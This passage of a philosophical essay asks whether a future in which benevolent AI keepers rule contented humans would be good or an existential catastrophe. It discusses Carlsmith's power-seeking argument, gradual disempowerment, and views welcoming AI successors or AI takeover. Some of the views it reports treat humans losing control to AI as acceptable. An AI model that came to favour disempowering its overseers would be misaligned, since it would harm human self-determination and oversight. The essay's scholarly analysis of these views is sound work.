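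This answer shows how Yudkowsky's objection differs from the republican one. A law that really bound the Minds would remove their unchecked power to interfere, which is Pettit's concern, but it would not resolve Yudkowsky's complaint.

He doesn't think good works can give human lives a point either. If the Culture's pleasant life is worth living, it needs no further justification, and if it isn't, helping other civilisations become like the Culture won't make it so. The galaxy might also run out of people to rescue. The Minds could rescue them faster anyway, so the jobs they find for humans are a kind of charity. Banks half agreed. He told Roberts that the Culture at its worst was like the lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the villagers, though he thought that was better than nothing.

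Yudkowsky would first build a superintelligence that is not a person and has no experiences. It could give people health and long lives without becoming another person in their lives. Humans would then grow more intelligent at whatever pace made for a good life, perhaps eventually becoming Minds. They would decide later what sort of galaxy they wanted and who should live in it. New beings might start out as Minds, or have emotions that let them live happily among beings greater than themselves. He also wanted to wait because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of conscious being, and he did not want to make that decision for everyone else.

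### What his readers said

One reader commented under the post that he wouldn't be the main character in any case, so he saw no reason to care whether a human or a Mind was. He just wanted the story to continue. Another asked to be sent to the Culture, and suggested that anyone whose life lost its meaning because it existed should modify themselves and leave him alone.

Others doubted that letting humans grow into Minds would work, because somebody would want to do it at once and everyone else would then live in that person's shadow. Yudkowsky suggested that time could run at different speeds for different people, so that nobody who grew slowly would fall behind. A later commenter objected that this would split society into groups that could hardly talk to each other, and that those least talented to begin with would know they could never catch up.

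The deeper problem with his plan is that a superintelligence without feelings could still do everything better than people can, so it would either make their efforts unnecessary or hold back to avoid doing so. It would not be a rival in the way a Mind is, because nobody would admire or envy it as a fellow being. That helps people who dread being overshadowed, but not people who want their work to be necessary.

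Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was only reporting his own intuitions, which seemed unusual even among the blog's readers. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could argue about what is worth having for its own sake except by describing cases that bring out the preference. That is a fair reply, but it means a reader who considers Aslan carefully and still doesn't mind him has made no mistake.

The comments also show that the phrase "having a point" is too vague for this argument. Someone who says that nothing would depend on the kept humans may mean that they couldn't achieve anything, that nobody would need them, or that they couldn't shape history. One of these can be true of a person without the others. A hermit who climbs a mountain in secret has achieved something, although nobody needed him to. A mediocre night nurse is badly needed but will never change history. Gavrilo Princip changed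 history when he shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, after the archduke's driver took a wrong turning, but he did nothing difficult or worthwhile.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process by which someone competently brings something about. An activity can meet this definition even if someone else could have done it more easily. Running a marathon is an achievement even though a bus covers the distance faster.

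Banks gave the same answer in *Look to Windward* (2000). The composer Ziller asks a Mind that could write music as good as his what the point is of anyone else writing a symphony. As quoted in Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, the Mind's avatar replies that the composer is the one who gets the feeling of achievement, and that listeners would know one of their own species had written the piece. A reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled that writing the symphony is then compared to climbing a mountain that a helicopter could reach.

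Chess has been a real test of the idea, because people kept playing after computers surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human can now compete with the best programs. Yet the website Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, and far more people follow matches between grandmasters than matches between computers. People evidently value the human effort as well as the quality of the moves.

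But not everyone feels this way. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost four games out of five to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Chess is also a favourable example because winning at it never had any use, whereas a woman who spends thirty years looking for a cure for malaria wants to end the disease. If the keepers have already eliminated it, she can repeat the research as an exercise, but it would be odd to say she had lost nothing.

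She would also lose the chance to be first. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912 and found that Roald Amundsen had been there five weeks earlier. Scott's journey had been just as hard, but he was bitterly disappointed. In the reference case, the keepers would probably have beaten humans to every discovery. They could leave some problems unsolved for humans to enjoy, but a mathematician who knew that would be a bit like a child at an Easter egg hunt who really finds the eggs but knows that an adult hid them.

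The kept humans can still achieve a great deal. They can learn the cello, raise a difficult child well or understand quantum mechanics, and these are as hard as they ever were, provided the keepers don't help too much. But they mostly can't achieve things whose value lies in solving a serious problem for the first time.

### Who needs you?

People can need you for what you do or for who you are. A patient with pneumonia needs a doctor, but any competent doctor will do. If the AI keepers are better at medicine, nobody needs human doctors. The same would be true of engineers, judges and anyone else whom strangers value for doing a job well.

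A ten-year-old whose father disappears won't be consoled if a more patient and better-informed guardian arrives the next morning, because she wants him. Similarly, if your oldest friend is dying, she may want you at her bedside even if the AI keepers have better things to say, because you shared a flat with her when she was twenty.

The keepers would still make even these people depend less on one another. If a father forgets to feed his daughter, the keepers will do it, so her life no longer depends on his being reliable. The keepers might also be such good company, always awake and never bored, that people drift away from their human friends. And they could raise children from birth, so that a child's first attachment is to them. The reference case leaves open whether they do. If they do, kept life loses one of the main things that would have given it a point, though the keepers' greater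 intelligence would not have forced them to take it away.

Banks may have conceded too much when he said that the Culture's people need Contact to feel useful. Each Culture citizen normally has a child, and a mother with a baby doesn't usually wonder whether anyone needs her. The Minds do take away the chance to be needed by strangers for one's skill. Many people want that, and some would feel its loss badly, as workers often do when they retire or their factory closes.

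### Who makes history?

In the reference case, the keepers decide whether there will be wars, who settles other planets and perhaps how many humans there are. Humans could still start a fashion, invent a style of music or found a religion, so they would still make their own cultural history, but within limits they could never change.

Defenders can say that nearly everyone is already in this situation. Heads of government, great scientists and founders of movements are a tiny share of the eight billion people alive today. Most of the others know that the history books won't mention them, and few conclude that their lives are pointless. It would be strange to call a kept life worthless for lacking something that most good lives have never had.

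This reply works well against Yudkowsky's talk of main characters if he means that each person should be one, but less well against the claim that humans should shape history together. In an election with fifty million voters, one vote will almost certainly not decide the result, but the result still depends on how everyone votes. The campaign against slavery likewise depended on thousands of people, most of them now forgotten, who signed petitions or refused to buy sugar. Under the keepers, the course of history would not depend on what humans did, even if they all acted together.

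People also take pride in what others of their kind have done. Hundreds of millions watched the moon landing, and many felt they had taken part. Kept humans might feel the same about what their keepers do, as the Culture's citizens feel about Contact, though chess fans don't take this kind of pride in computer programs. They cheer for the human champion because they feel he is one of them.

### A life of games

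Some philosophers think a future in which nobody needs to do anything could be ideal. Bernard Suits argued for this in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but refuses to carry it there, because she accepts the rules for the sake of the activity they make possible. Suits then imagined a Utopia in which machines supply every good on demand. No obstacle there is necessary, so all people can do is play games, and he concluded that game-playing must be what makes life worth living once everything else is taken care of. A person who likes carpentry could still build houses, but his carpentry would be a game because he could get a house at the press of a button.

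Heath thinks the Culture is very like this, and that life there is non-serious as a result. Suits saw the problem himself. Near the end of the book, his hero has a vision of the Utopians discovering that they have only been playing games. They can't bear it, so they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better, and then that the machines are their enemies, and they pass laws against using the machines. In time everyone believes again that carpentry and science are necessary for survival.

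This is a prediction about how people would react, but it doesn't show that they would be right. The kept humans evidently don't react this way, since they are content. They may have understood the value of games better than the Utopians did, or the keepers may have trained them not to mind.

Games can also matter a great deal to the people who play them. In Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), a champion named Gurgeh complains that people in the Culture have nothing to bet with, yet he cares so much about winning that he cheats in a match against a young girl. Jacobs points out that winning stays scarce in a society where nothing else is. He finds another example in *Look to Windward*, where people offer to go camping with people they can't stand in exchange for a ticket to Ziller's concert, although everyone can experience a perfect simulation for free. This is only Banks's guess about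 how people would behave, but it seems plausible given how hard people already try to get cup final tickets.

John Danaher draws on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks paid work is bad enough for most people that we should welcome losing it, but he worries that machines will also cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He considers two responses. In one, people merge with technology to stay useful, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of growing into Minds. In the other, which he prefers, they stop trying to control the world and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits. He calls this a virtual utopia, though it need not involve computer simulations, and he argues that it leaves room for real skill, virtue and friendship.

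Danaher's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a life of low stakes must be shallow. But he recommends that people choose such a life, partly because they could go on choosing among different ways of living. In the reference case, the keepers have permanently made the main choice for them, so even if he is right about games, it doesn't follow that life under keepers would be good.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over people's jobs, from deep redundancy, a harder problem in which leisure also loses much of its practical purpose. You wouldn't need to exercise to get fit if a pill could make you fitter, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into your brain. Even shopping would be pointless if an AI knew better than you what you would like.

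One of his answers is that people can adopt goals that include their own effort. A helicopter makes climbing a mountain pointless if you only want to be at the top, but no machine can do it for you if your goal is to get there on foot. He calls such purposes artificial when people adopt them to have something to do. He thinks other purposes would remain that nobody had to invent, such as keeping up a tradition, honouring the dead or doing what another person wants you in particular to do. If your sister wants you to sing at her wedding, hiring a better singer wouldn't give her what she wants.

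This seems right, and it means people who live together can keep giving one another things to do as long as they care who does them. But it doesn't restore the malaria researcher's purpose. She wanted her work to matter to people who would never hear of her, and her family's affection wouldn't give her that.

### Plumbers and keepers

Bostrom mostly assumes that people have solved their political problems, so he shows that humans could become redundant even in a world where nobody keeps them as pets. We can see how much of the objection concerns being kept by changing the reference case so that the keepers become advisers. They answer any question and offer any help, but humans run their own society and the advisers accept it when humans refuse.

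This change would do little for achievement. Chess would be as hard as before, and there would still be no malaria to cure. Strangers still wouldn't need human doctors, because the advisers would still be better at medicine. Anyone who finds these losses unbearable has reason to object to every world where superior minds are available to help, including one where humans are perfectly free.

The change would restore humans' ability to decide things together. They could vote on whether to settle Mars, and the result would stand even if the advisers had recommended something wiser. One of Yudkowsky's readers remarked that when a tap breaks we call a plumber, and don't feel that we have failed at self-reliance. We want responsibility for our ultimate aims, and we are happy to let experts handle the rest. That is a good defence of living with advisers, but it doesn't excuse the keepers, because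 unlike a plumber they decide how people live and can't be dismissed.

Free people could also do something about being useless. Like Suits's Utopians, they could ban the machines from some kinds of work, or they could ask the advisers to stay away, as Yudkowsky would like. They probably wouldn't ban the machines from medicine, because patients would die so that doctors could feel needed. But they might ban them from teaching or the law, and if they decided against any ban, they would at least have judged that the help was worth the loss, a judgement the kept humans could not put into effect.

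Even free humans would not direct the wider history of a galaxy full of Minds. They would be more like Icelanders, who run their own country but have very little influence over what the great powers do. Few Icelanders seem to think their lack of influence makes their lives pointless, though many would object if a great power took over governing Iceland.

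## Would the human-pet future be an existential catastrophe?

Someone could agree that the kept humans live well and that their lives have a point, and still think this future a disaster because of what humanity might otherwise have become. Philosophers call this kind of disaster an existential catastrophe, which roughly means the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example. Whether the reference case also counts depends partly on the definition, but every commonly used definition requires the reader to make a value judgement.

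### Flawed realization

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Besides extinction, he listed three ways to lose that potential. Humanity might stagnate permanently before reaching technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. It might reach maturity and ruin everything afterwards. Or it might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", which he called flawed realization.

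If the reference case belongs anywhere on this list, it belongs under flawed realization. Humans survive, and the keepers would presumably develop nearly every useful technology. The arrangement is also irremediable, because the humans can't change it and the keepers never will. Bostrom used "dismally" to mean that the future contains only a small part of the value that was possible. We can't tell from the five conditions of the reference case whether that is so, and Bostrom acknowledged that putting a scenario in this class requires a value judgement.

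Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean any intelligent life that originated on Earth, which includes the AI keepers. If they build a splendid civilisation while keeping humans as contented pets, humanity in this broad sense may have fulfilled its potential. One of his examples of flawed realization is a world in which machines have replaced people but are not conscious, so there is enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. He objects to that absence, so he would presumably judge the world differently if the machines were conscious and enjoying their lives.

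### Most of the expected value

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed a different definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and rules for thousands of years through inescapable surveillance, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The catastrophe is surely the takeover, not the volcano. But if people had a slight chance of escape, the loss would not be strictly permanent, and it would be unclear whether the takeover counted.

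They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value. The expected value of the future is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the human-pet future is worth 40. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of the best future and would otherwise have died out, the expected value of its future was 90. The keepers' takeover reduces that to 40, a loss of more than half, so it is an existential catastrophe. If humanity's chance had been 60 per cent, the takeover would reduce the expected value from 60 to 40, which is bad but not an existential catastrophe. If its chance had been 10 per cent, the takeover would quadruple the expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an existential eucatastrophe,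 which is more or less what Minsky meant by being lucky.

So to classify the human-pet future under this definition, we need to know what it replaced and how the 40 was chosen. Someone who thinks self-government is worth little might have chosen 95, and Sparrow might have chosen 5.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) mentions an odd consequence of defining existential catastrophes by expected value. If astronomers found that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future would fall, and the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe even though only people's knowledge had changed.

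### Dystopias that people want

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He thinks this potential depends on the set of futures open to humanity, but he deliberately didn't say how. Carlsmith reports that Ord considered measuring it by the best future still open, or by the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

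Carlsmith sees a difficulty with the first measure. An excellent future may still be open in the sense that a dictator or an AI system could choose it, even though it never will, just as Carlsmith could jump out of a window. The keepers in the reference case could hand power back tomorrow, so if the measure is taken literally, the best future is still open and humanity has lost nothing. Ord can't have meant that, but to avoid it he has to say who must be able to choose a future for it to count as open. If it must be humans, the reference case destroys nearly all of humanity's potential by stipulation. But Ord also wrote that "humanity" should include any new moral agents we give rise to, and the keepers might well be moral agents.

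Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by who wants them. In some, hardly anyone likes the way things are, but people can't coordinate to change it. In others, a small group imposes its wishes on everybody else. In desired dystopias, people want the world they have but are mistaken, because it falls far short of what they could have achieved. His examples of these include worlds that never recognise some serious injustice and worlds whose people replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

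The reference case looks like a desired dystopia, since everyone in it is content. The fit is imperfect because Ord's dystopians sustain their world by wanting it, whereas the kept humans couldn't get rid of their keepers even if they changed their minds. The more serious problem is that every inhabitant would deny living in a dystopia. Ord's category makes sense only if there is a standard by which a whole population can be wrong about its own world.

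Such a standard is plausible in some cases. If everyone were delighted with a society that depended on animal suffering nobody had noticed, outsiders could point to the animals as victims. The reference case may have no hidden victim. A critic then has to say that the humans lack something they don't want. Whether that is a loss depends on the theory of well-being and on how they came not to want it.

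### Carlsmith's last premise

Carlsmith was writing for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. He set out an argument with six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. Slightly condensed, it says that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people (65 per cent).
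2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth (65 per cent).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
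6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith added in May 2022 that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The first five steps are forecasts, while the sixth is largely a judgement about value. Carlsmith is nearly certain of the sixth step, so it barely lowers the result. If he had given it 50 per cent, the product would have been 2.7 per cent instead of 5.1.

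He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth step, but he gives reasons for it. One is that greater intelligence wouldn't lead AI systems to adopt good goals. If engineers build a system to lose at chess, he points out, it won't realise as it becomes cleverer that it ought to win or help the poor. He allows that the systems might turn out well anyway, for example because they are conscious and enjoy life, or because their goals partly match ours.

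His other reason is that humanity should not lose control before it is mature enough to choose well whether to share it. This doesn't assume that humans ought to stay in charge. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, particularly if they are conscious and cooperative, but that people should choose to do it, knowing what they are doing and why. At present they can't even tell which artificial systems deserve moral concern.

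Bostrom similarly argued in 2013 that since we may be deeply confused about what is ultimately valuable, we should preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. This is a good argument against letting the reference case come about, because a mistake made at the start would last forever. It is a weaker argument that the reference case is bad once it exists, because benevolent keepers far cleverer than we are might go on learning about value and correct mistakes that humans would never have noticed. The argument still applies in full if the keepers' idea of a good human life is fixed.

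### What the reviewers doubted

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, was one of a dozen people Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's draft. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he put the probability of the last step at only 75 per cent. He asked Carlsmith to imagine a benign dictator who does what most people today would think right in nearly everything, but is determined to remain dictator. If human values tend to get worse over time, the present generation might benefit from accidentally creating such a ruler.

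Garfinkel also doubted that human rule would be good for the AI systems. People might enslave conscious machines, create some that suffer, or allow far fewer of them to exist than would be best. People would probably never give up power on purpose, so losing it by accident might be the only way to prevent these outcomes. He added that competition might push all digital minds towards the same traits, whether or not engineers learned to control them. In that case, losing control would matter less than it seems, because much the same minds would have come to fill the future anyway.

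In each of these cases, Garfinkel compares the loss of human control with what humans would actually have done if they had kept it. People who are sure that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe often compare it with the best that humans could do. The reference case looks much worse next to a wise and generous human civilisation than next to one that keeps billions of conscious machines in misery.

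Other reviewers agreed with Garfinkel that the last step was open to doubt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave it 50 per cent because he thought that systems that escaped correction would probably have values only slightly different from ours, and perhaps better. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave it 80 per cent, and thought it plausible that in such cases humans should have handed power to the systems but wouldn't have. Excluding one reviewer who may have misread the question, those who estimated this step separately gave it between 50 and 98 per cent.

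Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad both gave 98 per cent, though Kokotajlo put the overall probability of catastrophe at 65 per cent and Thorstad put it at 0.00002 per cent.

Thorstad has since criticised the earlier steps in print, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he also lists ways to reject the last one. A future without humans might not be catastrophic if it is no loss when happy people never come to exist, if our descendants would have suffered, or if the beings that replaced us were wiser and more numerous. In the reference case humans still exist, so his second point applies differently. Someone who expects free humans to inflict a great deal of suffering on one another has a reason to welcome the AI keepers, because the humans they keep don't suffer.

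It is also unclear how much power people must lose before they count as disempowered. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what it means for humans to lose power and what would have to be true for powerful AI to cause this. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many forms could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

Garfinkel put the same question to Carlsmith, who replied that in his typical scenarios AI systems kill or imprison people. He also included cases where humans aren't persecuted but lack the resources and opportunities to pursue their ends, especially on the scale of the galaxy. He thought the benign dictator probably wouldn't count if humans remained free to direct a great many resources as they liked.

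By that test, the humans in the reference case are disempowered, since they control only what their keepers let them have. But Carlsmith's 95 per cent covers every way people might unintentionally lose power, including being murdered, and the reference case is among the mildest of these, so the figure is not his probability that the reference case is a catastrophe. His last step would not apply if people had knowingly voted to hand over power, though Ord could still say that they had voted for a desired dystopia.

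### Losing influence without a fight

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humans could lose power without any system trying to take it. Economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they have needed people to function. Firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably satisfied. As AI takes over more of the work and the thinking, institutions can manage without people and have less reason to consider what people want.

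Each loss of influence can make the others worse. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies depends less on its voters, and the companies can use their money to lobby for laws that suit them. People could resist by voting or by refusing to buy things, but both would matter less as their share of the economy shrank. They might also rely on AI systems for advice about how to vote. In 1970, Darrach imagined the early steps of something similar, with economists and generals delegating one decision after another to computers.

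In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and his colleagues say that an effectively irreversible loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had attacked anyone. Part of their concern is that people without any influence might eventually be unable to get food or protect themselves. In the reference case, the keepers provide food and protection forever, so the paper's conclusion applies only if influence matters for its own sake or for something other than safety. Many people think it does, but the mechanism the paper describes gives no additional reason to think so.

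The gradual version also makes it hard to say whether people chose the result. In an exchange published by Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel asked Carlsmith about the world in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which computer emulations of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith was inclined to count emulated humans as human. If they aren't, he thought a world that most humans would not have wanted on reflection would be a borderline case if it came about through a long series of trades, each agreed to by everyone involved.

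When Garfinkel asked whether humanity might lose its power a little each year, Carlsmith replied that he was more hopeful about a slow loss, because people would have time to notice and organise. He gave more weight to a few systems seizing power, or to many systems gaining it over perhaps less than five years.

### Ten billion pets or a full galaxy

The most influential reason for calling the human-pet future a catastrophe is that it would have far fewer people than a future in which humanity or its descendants spread through the galaxy. That future could have vastly more people than have ever lived. Invented figures show how much this difference affects the verdict. Suppose the keepers maintain ten billion humans on Earth, each with a welfare of 90, where 0 is a life no better for the person than never living. In the alternative, 10²⁰ free people live across the galaxy, each with a welfare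 of 70 because free people have more to worry about.

According to the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. The kept humans have 10¹⁰ × 90 = 9 × 10¹¹ units, and the free galaxy has 10²⁰ × 70 = 7 × 10²¹, which is nearly eight billion times as much. On this view, the human-pet future loses more than 99.9999999 per cent of the possible welfare and is almost as bad as extinction.

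Others hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone. Jan Narveson, who defended a view of this kind in 1973, wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The simplest version counts only people alive now. Suppose the eight billion people alive today would live to see either future. Each would have a welfare of 90 under the keepers and 70 in the free galaxy, so the human-pet future is better for all of them. The unborn trillions don't count, because nobody suffers from not having been born.

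On the total view, the human-pet future is a catastrophe because its population is small, not because the humans are pets. If the keepers filled the galaxy with 10²⁰ contented pets at a welfare of 90, that future would rank above the free galaxy. A future in which ten billion free people decided to stay on Earth forever would be nearly as bad as the human-pet future. Even raising the pets' welfare from 90 to 9,000 would leave almost all the potential value lost. The total view therefore offers little support to critics such as Sparrow, since it leads to their conclusion for a different reason.

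Each view has implications that are hard to accept. On the total view, 10²⁰ people with a welfare of only 0.001, whose lives are barely worth living, would be far better than ten billion people at 90. Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion. On the view that counts only people alive now, the future would be no worse if the keepers turned cruel in 2300, after everyone now alive had died.

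A better person-affecting view would count the misery of anyone who ever lives, but it might still imply that nothing is wrong with the reference case. The humans born under the keepers are not miserable, and most of them would never have existed in the free galaxy, so they can't complain that they would have been better off there (the non-identity problem).

Some people dread extinction for reasons that have little to do with the amount of welfare. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argued that to value something is partly to want it to last, and that if humanity died out, singing, friendship and jokes would disappear too. Others would regret that humans had left projects unfinished, such as a complete theory of the universe. In the human-pet future, humans would still sing and tell jokes, and the AIs would probably complete that theory. These are good reasons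 to think extinction much worse than the human-pet future, whereas on the total view there is almost no difference in value between them.

### The keepers' own lives

The calculation so far does not include the keepers. If they have no experiences, they add nothing to the total, however much they accomplish. But suppose there are 10²⁰ of them across the galaxy, each conscious and with a welfare of 80. Their lives add 8 × 10²¹ units, which is more than the free humans would have had in total. On the total view, the human-pet future is now better, although nothing has changed for the humans.

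If nobody knows whether the keepers are conscious, the verdict depends on the probability p that they are. Their expected welfare is p × 8 × 10²¹, which is less than half of the free galaxy's 7 × 10²¹ when p is below about 0.44. Someone who accepts the total view, uses Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition and had expected the free galaxy should therefore call the takeover a catastrophe if she thinks p is 40 per cent, but not if she thinks it is 50 per cent.

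Some people would welcome AI successors even if no humans survived. Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone. He said humans had succeeded their own predecessors, and that it was arrogant to think our form should last forever. The New York Times reported that Google co-founder Larry Page once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life.

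*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives a more careful argument. Shiller holds that we have a strong moral reason to make the future much better if we can do so without sacrificing much ourselves, and that we may one day be able to design artificial creatures whose lives go better than ours. He concludes that if we can create them, we should bring about our own extinction so that the Earth's resources can go to them.

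Anyone who accepts Shiller's argument should find the human-pet future easier to accept than replacement, because the successors get almost everything and humans survive comfortably on what must be a tiny share of the resources. A strict follower of the argument might even object that the successors devote too many resources to humans.

One reply is that humans may favour their own kind. In his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who arrive on Earth and conclude that they should manage human affairs. He thought it would be reasonable to resist them, and that the right question for anyone who sided with them was "Which side are you on?" This explains why a person might fight the keepers without denying that their lives are valuable. But there are limits to what loyalty to humans can justify, just as most people think parents may put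 their own children first but may not sacrifice a million strangers to do it.

### Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superintelligence soon would probably kill everyone, reject the case for successors without appealing to loyalty. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and want nothing we want. They also think humanity should build superintelligence one day, once people understand far better what they are doing. But they deny that an AI would make the future valuable just by being clever enough.

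One reason they give is that a superintelligence might not be conscious. Even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the galaxy with other flourishing conscious beings. Another is that most possible minds don't care whether other civilisations exist, so an AI with such a mind would take all the resources within reach and leave none for anyone else. A person who values a diverse future can't consistently give complete power to an AI that would make everything the same.

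Soares illustrates this with a parable he wrote in 2023. An engineer says the AI's goals probably won't be simple, and he welcomes this because he values complexity. At that moment, the AI becomes superintelligent, burns every human and the whole biosphere for fuel, and tears apart the stars of young alien civilisations. It fills the galaxies with puppets that vaguely resemble people and perform strange dances to satisfy drives left over from its training. The shows are extremely complex, and no two puppets ever speak the same words, but there is no audience, and the AI has no feelings, so it doesn't enjoy them either.

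The parable is a good answer to people who assume that whatever a superintelligence does must be worthwhile because it is intelligent or complicated, but it doesn't address Shiller's argument, which was about creatures designed to have better lives than ours. Soares might agree with Shiller about the value of such creatures. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he wrote that he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun. He and the more careful defenders of successors mostly disagree about which minds we would get.

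The reference case settles only part of that disagreement. It assumes that the keepers are good to humans, so they don't burn the biosphere for fuel. But it leaves open whether the keepers enjoy anything and what they do with the other stars. They might have filled the galaxy with many kinds of flourishing minds, or with unconscious machines that only keep ten billion humans comfortable. An impartial observer would want to know which before calling the outcome good.

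Even the first of these might not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares. They write in *If Anyone Builds It* that a tightly controlled future doesn't sound good to them, and that one locked forever into the values of 21st-century humans would be dystopian. Keepers who never change their minds about how humans should live might create something close to that, even if the rest of the galaxy were varied.

### The same forecast, two different risks

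Disagreement over what counts as a catastrophe also affects the AI risk estimates people report. Suppose Anna and Tom both think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 30 per cent chance of the human-pet future, and a 60 per cent chance that humans and AI systems flourish together, with neither ruling the other. Anna thinks the human-pet future would be acceptable, so she reports a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. Tom thinks it would destroy humanity's potential, so he reports 40 per cent.

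Tom knows nothing about AI that Anna doesn't, but anyone who saw only their two figures would conclude that he was more pessimistic about the technology. If half of a large group of experts were like Anna and half like Tom, their average estimate would be 25 per cent, even though none of them believed that number.

A third person might think that the human-pet future loses exactly half of what is valuable. Her expected loss would be 10 per cent from extinction plus half of 30 per cent, which also makes 25 per cent. But she couldn't give that figure if asked for the risk of catastrophe, because she would have to count the whole 30 per cent or none of it.

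In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. Each researcher had to decide whether comfortable captivity would be as severe as extinction, and the answers don't show what they decided.

The difference would matter if Anna and Tom had to judge a policy. Suppose one policy makes it less likely that AI will kill everyone, but the people it saves all become AI's pets. Another makes it more likely that humans will share power with AI, but adds some risk of extinction. The table shows how each policy would change the forecast Anna and Tom share and the existential risk each of them reports.

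| | Extinction | Human-pet future | Shared flourishing | Risk Anna reports | Risk Tom reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 10% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Policy that prevents killing | 2% | 38% | 60% | 2% | 40% |
| Policy that protects shared power | 15% | 10% | 75% | 15% | 25% |

Anna and Tom could have the same evidence about AI and still give a government opposite advice. Anna would say the first policy removes most of the danger and the second makes things worse, while Tom would say the first achieves nothing and the second is well worth having.

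## How much of the disagreement is about values rather than facts?

Anna and Tom agreed on every forecast, so only their values could explain why they gave a government opposite advice. People who argue about the human-pet future seldom share all their forecasts. One may be imagining keepers who stay kind forever and the other keepers who lose interest after a century, and they can argue about freedom without noticing that they expect different futures.

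### Four sources of disagreement

Two people can reach opposite verdicts for at least four reasons, and each has its own test.

1. They make different predictions. One expects the keepers' care to last and the other doesn't. Ask the critic whether she would still object if it were certain to last.
2. They have different pictures in mind. One imagines a spa and the other a zoo. Ask each to describe an ordinary Tuesday in a kept human's life, then ask both to judge the same Tuesday.
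3. They use different baselines. One compares this future with extinction, and the other with life today or the best future humans could reach. Ask both to rank the same list of futures from worst to best.
4. They have different values. Get them to accept the same prediction, picture and baseline, and see whether their verdicts still differ.

The reference case settles some of the factual questions in advance by stipulating that the keepers stay kind and the humans are content. But it doesn't specify a baseline for comparison, and people don't always accept what a thought experiment stipulates. For example, some of the students who refused Nozick's experience machine worried that it might break down.

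A critic who says "even if" is usually talking about values. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has denied wanting humanity to hand its decisions over to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his post on X, in which he noted that defenders of autocracy have always claimed it makes better and faster decisions. "Even if this were true (which I doubt!)", he wrote, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he said the same argument applied word for word to government by AI. He passes the first test because his verdict doesn't change when he grants the prediction for the sake of argument. He doesn't say what he would think if everyone under the AI were also sincerely content, but his "never" suggests he would still object.

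### Would a superintelligence keep humans at all?

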